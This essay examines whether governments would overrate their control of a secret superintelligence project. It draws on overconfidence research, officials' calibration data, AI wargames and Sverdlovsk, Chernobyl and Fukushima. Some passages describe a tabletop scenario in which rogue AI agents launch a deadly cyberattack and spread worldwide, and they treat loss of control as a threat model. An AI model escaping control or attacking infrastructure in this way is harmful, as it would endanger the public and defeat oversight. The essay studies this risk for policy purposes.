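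Weinstein's second study suggested that people are optimistic about their own chances partly because they think of their own advantages and precautions and forget that others have them too. Students listed what they thought affected their own chances, and a second group read these lists before comparing their own chances with others'. The second group's optimism shrank but did not disappear. A government probably knows its own safety plans in detail and its rival's hardly at all.

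Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a paper that reuses Weinstein's title, showed that people with no bias could give the same answers. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain how with the example of lung cancer, which about 6 percent of people in Britain get. Suppose that everyone knew their own future and rated their risk from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6 percent who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94 percent, whose risk is zero instead of 6 percent, modestly circle −1. The average answer is

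0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

This looks like optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. For the responses to average zero, the unlucky few would have to circle a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's. Small samples add to the apparent optimism because they are more likely to contain too few unlucky people than too many. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, so their own risk looks low by comparison even if they have judged it sensibly.

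These artefacts should make people look optimistic about rare bad events and pessimistic about rare good ones, whereas wishful thinking should make them optimistic about both. Harris and colleagues tested this on 102 students with 40 events, many from Weinstein's list, but with rarer good events. As in Weinstein's study, the students rated themselves less likely than average to suffer the bad events, but they also rated themselves less likely than average to enjoy the good ones. An event's perceived frequency explained 58 percent of the differences in ratings between events, and its desirability explained nothing by itself. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that allowed for the artefacts and found no remaining optimism.

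Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)*, had proposed a psychological explanation for the same pattern. On their account, people do make the mistake of thinking about their own chances and neglecting everyone else's, so they feel safer than others from any rare danger. A government that made this mistake would reason that its own AI will probably stay under control and forget that its rival's probably will too.

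The dispute continues over a newer method that doesn't ask people to compare themselves with others. Participants estimate their chance of suffering some misfortune, see a figure for the average person, and then estimate again. In several studies, people changed their estimates more when the figure was good news than when it was bad. In 2016 Shah and colleagues argued that this too was a statistical artefact, because the pattern reversed when they asked about good events. Garrett and Sharot found no such reversal a year later. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, then reran the 2016 design with figures that made the good and bad news equally surprising. They again found optimism, though in only 51 people. If governments update this way, a run of mixed safety results would slowly lower a government's estimate of its own risk, even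 if the results ought to leave it unchanged.

### Why hard tasks make people think less of themselves than of others

Researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean several different things, which causes much of this confusion. In *The trouble with overconfidence*, Moore and Healy measured overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in the same people. They gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each, some easy and some very hard. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen participant.

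On the hard quizzes, the students answered 0.71 questions correctly on average but thought they had answered 1.50 correctly. Yet they placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other participant. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own scores but placed themselves about half a point too high.

Moore and Healy explain this without any vanity. People start with an expectation, then adjust it in the light of what they learn. In simplified form,

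estimate = w × expectation + (1 − w) × evidence

where the weight w is larger when the evidence is poorer. People know less about others than about themselves, so their estimates of others stay closer to what they first expected. A student who expects to score 5 and finds the quiz horribly hard lowers the estimate of her own score a long way, but not far enough, and lowers her estimate of the other student's score even less. She ends up both overrating herself and thinking that the other student did better.

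The same reasoning applies to two states that face equal risks of losing control. Suppose a state gives its expectation a weight of 0.4 when judging its own project and 0.8 when judging its rival's. These weights are only illustrative, but they show how the two errors can differ.

| Case | Risk expected at first | What the evidence suggests | True risk for both | Estimate of own risk | Estimate of rival's risk |
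|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is harder than expected | 5% | 40% | 40% | 26% | 12% |
| Control is easier than expected | 30% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Tests are falsely reassuring | 30% | 5% | 40% | 15% | 25% |
| State distrusts its rival | 5% (own), 60% (rival) | 40% | 40% | 26% | 56% |

If control is harder than expected, the state underestimates its own risk and underestimates its rival's even more. If control is easier than expected, the state thinks it is safer than its rival, but it also overestimates its own risk, so it is more likely to hold back than it should be.

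So whether the findings on hard tasks apply depends on what governments expected. Controlling a superintelligence sounds like a hard task, but an official may think of loss of control as a rare accident. People judge rare dangers as they judge easy quizzes. Moore and Healy cite surveys in which Americans overestimated their risk of injury in a terrorist attack but thought other Americans were in greater danger, and in which women did the same with breast cancer. An official who thought about loss of control this way would overestimate the risk of losing control of their own state's AI and think the risk was even greater for the rival's AI.

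If the evidence is accurate and a state starts with the same expectation for both sides, these errors cannot make it too confident in its control of its own AI and also lead it to think its rival's AI is more likely to escape than its own. That combination would be the most dangerous for an agreement.

### What could make a rival look less competent?

Reassuring but misleading tests may be one cause of this overconfidence. Present AI systems are much easier to control than a superintelligence would be, and a state that finds them easier to control than it feared will, by Moore and Healy's logic, start to think it is better at this than others. Similarly, beginning drivers, who find driving difficult, rate themselves below average, while experienced drivers rate themselves above average. If the state then carries its confidence over to a much more capable system, it will both underestimate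 its own risk of losing control and wrongly believe that its risk is lower than its rival's. For example, it might estimate the risk at 15 percent for itself and 25 percent for its rival when the true figure is 40 percent for both.

Distrust could have the same effect. When a state has poor information about a rival, its estimate of the rival's care stays close to what it already expected, and states rarely expect the best of their enemies. Such an expectation is hard to correct if the state also explains away the evidence against it. The psychologist Thomas Pettigrew proposed in 1979 that prejudiced people put an outgroup's bad behaviour down to its character and its good behaviour down to luck, special effort or circumstances. Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies of such explanations in 1990 and found limited support for the idea. People tended to blame an outgroup's failures on a lack of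 ability and to explain away its successes.

If this holds for AI, officials would blame a rival's loss of control over its AI on sloppy engineers or the rival's political system, but blame their own on a bug they had since fixed. The first explanation does more harm to self-deterrence. Both sides share the underlying technology, so an accident in a rival's laboratory should also raise a state's estimate of its own risk, but a state that blames the rival's character would not revise that estimate.

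The amount of information can matter as well as its tone. Moore and Healy discuss work by Klaus Fiedler, who argued that when most of what people hear about two groups is good, they come to prefer the group they hear more about, which is usually their own. Officials who read a hundred reports of successful safety tests at home and two from abroad might form a better opinion of their own laboratories for this reason alone. Moore and Healy add that this happens only if the news is better than people expected. Officials who already thought highly of both sides would not change their minds.

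A state may also underestimate the risk of its own AI because it picks the plan that looks safest. Klusowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, who found that people seem overoptimistic about what they choose because they tend to choose options they have already overrated. Suppose a government compares ten plans for controlling its AI, each with a true risk of 20 percent, and its estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 5 points. The plan that looks safest will seem to carry a risk of only about 12 percent. If the government then judges its rival by a typical plan, forgetting that the rival will also have picked the best one it could find, it will think the rival's project is considerably more dangerous than its own.

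In other experiments, people are too pessimistic about how they compare with their rivals. When negotiators face a deadline that binds both sides equally, buyers and sellers each believe that it hurts them more than the other side. In another study, students about to compete in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves, on average, a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student. States that find AI safety slow and frustrating may likewise think their rivals find it easier.

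### From everyday risks to superintelligence

No participant in these experiments compared a nation's engineers with an enemy's or judged an event that had never happened. Most of the dangers studied in Weinstein's tradition, such as divorce and lung cancer, are familiar and have known frequencies. But some of the factors that make people more or less optimistic about those dangers have counterparts in AI.

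According to a review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, summarised in *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, people are less inclined to think themselves safer than others when they have no personal control over the event, have already experienced it, compare themselves with someone close to them, or are about to receive feedback. Almost none of these conditions would apply to a government with a secret AI project. It would feel that it had some control, would never have lost control of a superintelligence, and would be comparing itself with a distant adversary. It might also get no feedback until it was too late to use it.

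Surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic give some idea of how people judge a new danger. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a survey of about 8,700 people, found that respondents thought themselves less likely than others to catch the virus (by 0.8 standard deviations). They were less optimistic about how ill they would become (0.35 standard deviations), partly because they felt more able to avoid infection than to affect its course. But optimism may take time to develop. *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection* found that optimists were the largest group in most European samples, but not in the first stage of the epidemic. These surveys share the weakness that Harris and Hahn identified, so they are better evidence of how optimism varies than of how much of it is mistaken.

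People may also be more cautious about superintelligence than about everyday risks. In two of their studies, Harris and colleagues found that people overestimated the chances of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones, and few outcomes would be more severe than losing control of a superintelligence. Klusowski and colleagues mention earlier research in which people were more likely to show the illusion of control with 50 cents at stake than with $5. This trend may not extend to stakes as high as national survival, but if it does, governments should be less prone to the illusion than lottery players.

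People also grow less confident as a test approaches, and when the test is real rather than hypothetical. Moore and Healy list this among the effects their theory cannot explain. This pattern suggests that a government could approve a secret project with confidence and lose that confidence only when the system was nearly finished. Self-deterrence might still work then, but the government would already have spent the money and broken the agreement, and perhaps given its rival a reason to start a project too.

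Overprecision, unlike the other two kinds of overconfidence, appeared on quizzes of every difficulty in Moore and Healy's experiment, and it was worst when people knew least. Before seeing the questions, students gave ranges that they were about 90 percent sure contained the true score, but only 55 percent of the ranges did. After they took the quiz, 86 percent did. The students did not get better at estimating their own scores over 18 rounds, although they learned the true score after each one. A government estimating its risk of losing control of a superintelligence is like a student who has not yet seen the questions, and it may have only one chance. If its advisers do no better than the students did at that stage, the ranges they hold with 90 percent confidence will miss the true risk nearly half the time.

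## Do officials and governments share these biases?

Professional experience does not seem to eliminate overprecision. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. All were attending advanced military education programmes in Canada, Europe or the United States, and in most classes more than 90 percent of students took part. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

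A single probability estimate is hard to fault, because a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. Friedman therefore looked at many estimates together. If the officials had been well calibrated, 90 percent of the statements they rated 90 percent likely would have been true, but only 57 percent were. Of the statements they rated 10 percent likely, 32 percent were true. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

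Friedman also calculated each official's Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimates and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. An estimate of 90 percent scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is false. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280. They did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but 68 percent of them were so overconfident that they would have scored better by answering 50 percent every time. The officials as a group were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online to take one of the same surveys.

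Officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement Friedman put to them. He asked half of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 percent, but over 280 questions they came to 110 percent. The wording of a question about AI might therefore change what a state decides. Suppose that the extra ten points divide evenly between the two wordings, and that officials would otherwise put the risk of losing control at 10 percent. They would say 15 percent if asked how likely they are to lose control, but 95 percent if asked how likely they are to keep it, which implies a risk of only 5 percent. A state that builds only when the risk is below 10 percent would then comply if its officials were asked the first question,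 but build if they were asked the second.

Brief training improved officials' estimates. Friedman showed randomly chosen officials how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent an average of two minutes reading this and then scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from making less certain estimates. The trained officials still did worse on average than if they had always answered 50 percent. Each official took only one survey, so the study could not measure how long the effect lasts.

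These were quick answers to a survey, and governments can take more care over a decision about superintelligence. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts had been too cautious. Friedman replies that first impressions shape later analysis, and that leaders sometimes skip the analysis. He notes that senior members of the George W. Bush administration assumed the US military could easily stabilise Iraq and made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading. He also warns that the survey results may not apply to countries such as China, which don't send officials to these programmes.

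Friedman measured how certain officials were about facts, not how much they thought their own state could control. An overprecise official could be as wrongly certain that a secret AI project would end in disaster as that it would succeed. Researchers have had to study how people behave in conflicts to find out whether governments overrate themselves.

### Do biases favour hawks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argue in *Hawkish Biases* (2009) that the biases psychologists have recently discovered favour hawkish decisions in conflict "almost without exception". In an earlier article, quoted in American Heritage's *Optimism in War*, they wrote that leaders tend to exaggerate their adversaries' evil intentions and to be too hopeful when fighting starts. Renshon says in Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* that leaders are too hopeful because they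 exaggerate their own strengths, have an illusion of control, and are unrealistic about how things will turn out.

Of the biases Kahneman and Renshon list, the illusion of control matters most for self-deterrence, but 17 experiments by Klusowski and colleagues have since weakened the evidence for it. We also can't tell how strong any of the biases is from the fact that they all push in the same direction. Most of them concern decisions about an enemy, whereas a government starting a secret AI project has to judge its own technology, which may involve different habits of thought.

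Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues ran a wargame in 2006, which Kahneman and Renshon cite in the chapter extracts published by Econlib (2015). The players came from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and not all of them were students. They ranked themselves against the other players before the game, then chose between moves such as negotiating, surrendering and fighting in each of six rounds. Overconfident players made more unprovoked attacks, according to *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011).

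The players in this experiment ranked themselves against each other, so it concerned overplacement, and it suggests that overplacement can lead to aggression. A state's chance of winning a war depends on how strong it is compared with its enemy, so a state that wrongly thinks it is stronger will also overestimate its chance of winning. But a superintelligence would be no easier to contain if the rival's engineers were worse. The wargame is therefore better evidence about how willing a state will be to race a rival than about how safe it will think its own AI is.

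Johnson (2004), in *Overconfidence and War*, similarly argues from history that leaders, like other people, hold exaggerated ideas of their own virtue, their control over events and their future. He examines these illusions in two crises that led to war (1914 and Vietnam) and two that did not (Munich and the Cuban missile crisis). Before the wars, leaders overestimated themselves and underestimated their adversaries. In the other two crises, Johnson thinks weaker illusions may have allowed leaders to pursue peaceful solutions.

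Johnson's evidence is more convincing than a study of wars alone because it includes two crises that ended peacefully. But he chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and once a war has gone badly, it is easy to read the hopes of those who started it as delusions. Four cases also can't show how often confident leaders stay at peace. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman cite a much larger set. Since 1500, states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them, and since 1945 they have lost most of them. This suggests poor judgement by those who start wars, although a state may also knowingly gamble on a poor chance of winning if it thinks the alternative is worse.

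### Do groups correct their members' mistakes?

Governments usually make large decisions in groups, and a group might catch one person's errors. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this in three large experiments. One was on reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. Another was on the intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that people meant the harm they caused. The third was on people's greater willingness to gamble when they are trying to avoid a loss.

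All three could affect decisions about AI. Officials might dismiss a rival's warning about a dangerous technique because it came from the rival, or mistake an accident with the rival's AI for an attack. If they thought they were falling behind, they might also gamble on a secret project they would otherwise refuse.

Group discussion did not reliably reduce these biases. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette article *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to choose hawkish policies. Kertzer added that group discussion would probably not have made Vladimir Putin less willing to take risks in Ukraine.

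The experiments did not cover overconfidence, however, so it remains possible that a cabinet would correct a leader who overrated the state's control of its AI. Friedman's survey of earlier work suggests that groups with diverse views sometimes reduce individual errors, because members hear things they had not considered, while like-minded people can push each other to extremes. Secrecy makes it harder for an AI project to include diverse views, because few people can know about the project and those who object to it are probably the least likely to be told.

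### Leaders who think they have no choice

Leaders facing a disaster often claim to have less control than they really have. Tierney (*The Iron Dice*, 2024) calls this fatalism, the belief that one has little or no control over events. He argues that leaders take credit for good outcomes and blame outside forces for bad ones because this protects them from feeling responsible. For example, Putin described the quick and almost bloodless annexation of Crimea in 2014 as Russia's own decision, but after 2022 he described the much bloodier war in Ukraine as something others had forced on Russia.

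Tierney cites experiments with the same pattern, in which people pressed a button that was only loosely connected to a light. They overestimated their influence over the light when it came on often, which counted as winning, and were much more sceptical that they had any when it rarely came on. Both tendencies were stronger in people who had already settled on a course of action and were carrying it out. If governments are similar, officials may feel more in control of an AI project after they have approved it than while they were considering it, at least as long as it goes well. Moore and Healy mention a contrary finding, that people lose confidence as a test approaches.

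The case of Japan in 1941 suggests that fatalism does not always strengthen self-deterrence, even though a leader who feels unable to control events has reason to fear building a superintelligence. Japanese leaders thought that war with the United States was unavoidable. When a report concluded that Japan's war production was only a tenth of America's, the army ordered all copies destroyed without disputing the finding. Yet they were confident and inventive about how to fight. Admiral Yamamoto's staff studied an earlier British attack on the Italian fleet and developed wooden-finned torpedoes that could run in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor.

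A government could think about AI in the same way, believing both that somebody will build a superintelligence whatever it does and that its own engineers can solve the practical problems of controlling one. The first belief weakens self-deterrence as much as the second. Like a ruler who expects to lose power anyway, a fatalist sees compliance as a loss, because they expect the disaster to come from someone else's laboratory if not from their own. Even a state that rightly fears its own AI then has little reason to hold back. Tierney adds that fatalistic leaders tend to think the enemy is free to choose peace, so they may see no contradiction in demanding that the rival stop.

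Tierney expects autocrats to be more prone to extreme fatalism than elected leaders. Autocrats cannot easily blame a legislature or a coalition partner for a bad decision, and few people around them will question their excuses. In 1914 German leaders could have stopped the war but thought it was out of their hands, while British leaders thought they could stop it but probably could not. American leaders in 1941 may also have overestimated their power to deter Japan. If that pattern held for AI, the greater danger would be an illusion of control in Washington and fatalism in Beijing. But Tierney compares only two democracies with two non-democracies, and the non-democracies did the most to start the wars, so their leaders had more to excuse.

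Some fatalistic talk is just an excuse. Tierney thinks the Japanese leaders were sincere, because they said the same things in private as in public. Outsiders judging a present-day government usually have only its public statements.

### Does overconfidence pay?

If overconfidence were simply a mistake, overconfident states should have lost out to the others. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman tested this with a computer model of 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state estimates its own strength by multiplying the true value by a confidence factor, but estimates its neighbours' strength correctly. It picks the neighbour it is most likely to beat, and attacks if it estimates its chance of winning as better than even. The outcome depends on true strength and luck. The winner takes a province, and a state that loses its capital breaks up.

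Overconfident states usually came to dominate the map. In one typical run, the kind of state that did so overrated its own strength about fourfold. Johnson and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lottery effect. Overconfident states start more wars, and although many of them are destroyed, a few win several wars in a row and become too large to beat. States with the most extreme confidence do badly, and so does overconfidence in general if every state is already willing to attack at poor odds. Overconfidence works best when states are otherwise too cautious and pass up wars they would probably win.

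These benefits depend on how bad failure is. Johnson and colleagues note that overconfidence may help when the stakes are high enough that the gains from risky ventures outweigh the occasional failures. By the threshold formula, a 20 percent risk of losing control is already too high if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good.

Failure is often fatal in the model too, but only for the state that fails, and surviving states whose risks succeed can take over its territory. Suppose that ten states each build a superintelligence with a 20 percent chance of losing control, and that their chances are independent. If a failure destroyed only the state responsible, eight of the ten would survive on average. If a single failure destroyed everyone, the chance that anyone survived would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The argument that overconfidence benefits states therefore fails if loss of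 control is a global catastrophe, though it would still have some force if the damage stayed within one country.

The model may still explain why governments are overconfident. Johnson and colleagues suggest that overconfidence could have spread among states through selection, learning or human evolution, and could persist even if it no longer brings benefits. On this view, governments' current attitude to risk comes from past gambles that always left some survivors.

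### How players respond to AI crises

Officials and experts have also acted out AI crises in exercises, which give a rough idea of whether they would see loss of control as their own problem or blame an adversary. The largest series is RAND's "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. According to RAND's Girven, the team had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025.

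*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers after a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first round, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

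Players in all four sessions first wanted to know who had carried out the attack, and Smith and colleagues sum up the issue partly as "Was There Any PRC [People's Republic of China] Involvement?" The answer mattered because the two possibilities called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could therefore make an enemy of a country whose help it needed.

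This does not show that the players thought American AI was safer than Chinese AI. Asking about China was reasonable after an unexplained cyberattack, and the scenario raised the possibility of a hostile state. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) likewise began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference. The seven key issues listed by Smith and colleagues are more telling, because they include what a rogue AI might want and how to communicate with it, but not whether an American company had built it.

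Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe another scenario in a companion report. Players heard that China had begun a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year. An American company then announced that it had already built AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

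*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. To act against the company, ministers would have had to admit that they had failed to govern it properly, and accept the consequences of turning on a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks. The scenario concerned misuse, but a government that had staked its prestige on a secret superintelligence project would have the same reasons not to examine the project's risks closely.

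The exercise closest to a secret AI race is Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. The facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait in almost all the games, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

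In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with substantial resources for AI research cheated. Teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it themselves until the end or tried to get others to pay for it.

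Ignorance cannot explain these results, because in at least 25 of the games most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and they could see that the outcome depended on dice. The players also did not assume that China would be the reckless one. Although most games took place in Britain or elsewhere in the West, the teams playing China typically behaved more responsibly than those playing the United States. In some games, however, the China team attacked because American companies were neglecting safety, and perhaps also because of security fears. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how likely the players thought a disaster was, so overconfidence is only one possible explanation. The players may instead have understood the danger and accepted it because they were afraid of losing.

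The games may also make people look more reckless than they would be in office. Teams often chose to deploy in the last turn, when they had nothing left to protect, and a player who has spent hours building a superintelligence may just want to see what it does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also rely largely on the memories of three facilitators, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

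## Have states judged their own dangerous technologies safer than their rivals'?

Unlike players in a simulation, governments have run programmes that could harm their own people. Four cases give some idea of what officials thought about the risk: Soviet biological weapons, nuclear power, nuclear arsenals and the first atomic test. Officials often overrated the safety of their own programmes. They less often claimed to be safer than a rival, and some of those claims were true. Fear of an accident at home led governments to move a factory, modify reactors and ground some bombers, but it rarely led them to give up a technology.

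### Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 convention

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest precedent for a secret AI project. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. Any germ that escaped from the laboratories would have infected Soviet citizens first.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) used interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and weather records to trace the outbreak to the facility. Most of the victims lived or worked in a strip about 4 km long directly downwind of it, and livestock died along the same line as far as 50 km away. Meselson and colleagues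 counted 66 deaths. The government had listed 68, but they removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man.

The best evidence of what officials believed about the danger is the laboratory's location. It stood inside a city. Its compound, Compound 19, had apartment blocks for about 5,000 people, and the army base next door had apartments for another 10,000. Five of the dead lived in Compound 19. The location could mean that officials trusted their safeguards or that they didn't care much about the neighbours.

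Kanatjan Alibekov, once a deputy head of the programme's civilian side, told the American television series Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. His estimate that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city is probably too high. At a ceramics factory in the path of the spores, 1 to 2 percent of the workers fell ill, and the same rate across the whole city would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases. Still, a government has good reason to reconsider its programme when it learns that one forgotten filter could make that many people ill.

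The leadership almost certainly knew. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov. Yet the programme continued unabated until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, according to *Anthrax in USSR* (2011), a blog post. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibekov, who later took the name Ken Alibek, writes that Moscow moved anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, a remote site in Kazakhstan, where he developed a more potent version. In 1994, American scientists suspected that Compound 19 itself was still operating, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

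Alibek also says that he and his colleagues assumed the United States was still secretly making biological weapons after renouncing them in 1969. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in 1991. Believing that a rival is cheating is different from believing that it is careless, but it can also defeat self-deterrence in a trust dilemma.

The Soviet leaders may not have misjudged the risk. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so even a much worse leak would not have threatened the state's survival, and leaders who placed little value on the victims' lives could accept that risk. The programme also worked on smallpox, which is contagious. In 1971 a smallpox outbreak in the port of Aralsk killed three people, and a former senior Soviet health official later blamed it on a weapons test. The smallpox work continued too, though vaccination gave most of the Soviet population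 some protection. Losing control of a superintelligence would threaten the leaders themselves, so their indifference to the deaths in Sverdlovsk is weak evidence that they would also ignore that danger.

### Soviet and Western reactors

Officials talked about nuclear power far more openly than about germ weapons, though usually to reassure people. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after it lost its cooling water. A year later the Soviet academician Mikhail Styrikovich told readers of a popular magazine that nuclear power plants were "perfectly safe". *Chernobyl Notebook* (Medvedev 1989), by a nuclear engineer who had worked at the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine, quotes several such assurances.

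Andranik Petrosyants, who chaired the Soviet state committee on atomic energy, overestimated the safety of rivals' nuclear plants as well as his own country's. He said that experience in the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France, Japan and elsewhere showed that plants were completely safe if operators followed the rules.

In February 1986, two months before a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, the official magazine *Soviet Life* printed an interview with Ukraine's power minister, Vitalii Skliarov (Rylskii 1986, *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*). Asked how safe nuclear plants near big cities were, he put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years". Chernobyl's chief engineer added that even if the incredible happened, automatic systems would shut the reactor down within seconds. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was at least as optimistic. It estimated the chance of a core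 meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

In private, some Soviet officials were less sure. About a year before Chernobyl, Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, told a meeting of ministry officials that God was still sparing them, since they had "not yet had a Pennsylvania". Medvedev says that the people who operated the plants never shared the scientists' optimism and thought they were very close to disaster. But the government reserved the details of the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania for the top leadership. Lower-level staff, including the operators who most needed to learn from the accident, got only fragments that did not contradict the official line.

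Leaders can also be badly informed about their own country's technology. Aleksandrov told the magazine Ogonek that neither he nor anyone else had known about the experiment at Chernobyl that directly caused the accident. Tony Benn, a former British energy secretary, complained that officials had hidden leaks of radioactive material at the Windscale plant from him while he was the responsible minister, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* He first learned of them from the news. When a head of government asks how safe a secret AI project is, the people who answer may be honest but not know.

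After Chernobyl, many people in the West treated the accident as a Soviet problem. In *Innovation and Conservatism in the New Soviet Leadership* (1986), Zhores Medvedev's interviewer thought the official and press reaction implied that everything was "entirely different over there". Critics of the Soviet Union called the reactor's design primitive and suspected poor workmanship. *Chernobyl Politics and Market Share*, a commentator's blog post on Atomic Insights, links the rivalry between capitalism and communism to the constant claim that no Western country would have licensed such a reactor. Some Americans disagreed at the time. *It Can Happen Here*, Oconnor's column in Harvard's student newspaper, argued that the United States was about as lax on reactor safety as it accused Moscow of being, and that the same disaster could happen in America.

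The West was broadly right that its reactors were safer than Soviet ones, though rivalry also made the claim attractive. The Chernobyl reactor could gain power as its cooling water turned to steam, which made a runaway reaction possible, and it had no full containment building like the one that held in most of the radioactivity at Three Mile Island. According to an article in Russia in Global Affairs, the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes, while the team at Chernobyl broke the operating rules and switched off one safety system after another, which exposed the reactor's flaws.

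### How Japan explained away other countries' accidents

A country could have safer reactors than the Soviet Union and still have a major accident. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The reactors were of an American design and had containment structures, but they still released large amounts of radioactive material.

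Several inquiries blamed the Fukushima accident on a belief that such accidents could not happen in Japan. A government-appointed panel, quoted in Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*, found that officials and utilities had held to a myth of nuclear safety and the notion that "severe accidents do not happen at ...". The International Atomic Energy Agency reached the same view in 2015, describing a belief that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable", The Japan Times (2015) reported.

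A separate parliamentary inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, described how the belief had formed. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that when Japan's self-confidence was soaring, a small elite had less and less regard for anything "not invented here". The same ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the industry avoided learning from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This is the clearest case of overplacement in these histories, although not all the foreign countries were Japan's rivals.

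According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Japan's nuclear sector created a myth of complete safety to win public acceptance, and companies and regulators then came to believe it. Many people even took accidents abroad as a sign that Japan's plants were very safe. A utility that has promised complete safety also has trouble asking for improvements, because it would have to admit that the promise was false.

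This belief affected how Japan regulated its nuclear plants, which were designed to withstand a fixed set of accidents and natural disasters. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2* recounts that after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the rest of the world paid more attention to accidents beyond those design limits. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission discussed such accidents too, but in 1992 it left precautions against them to the utilities' own initiative.

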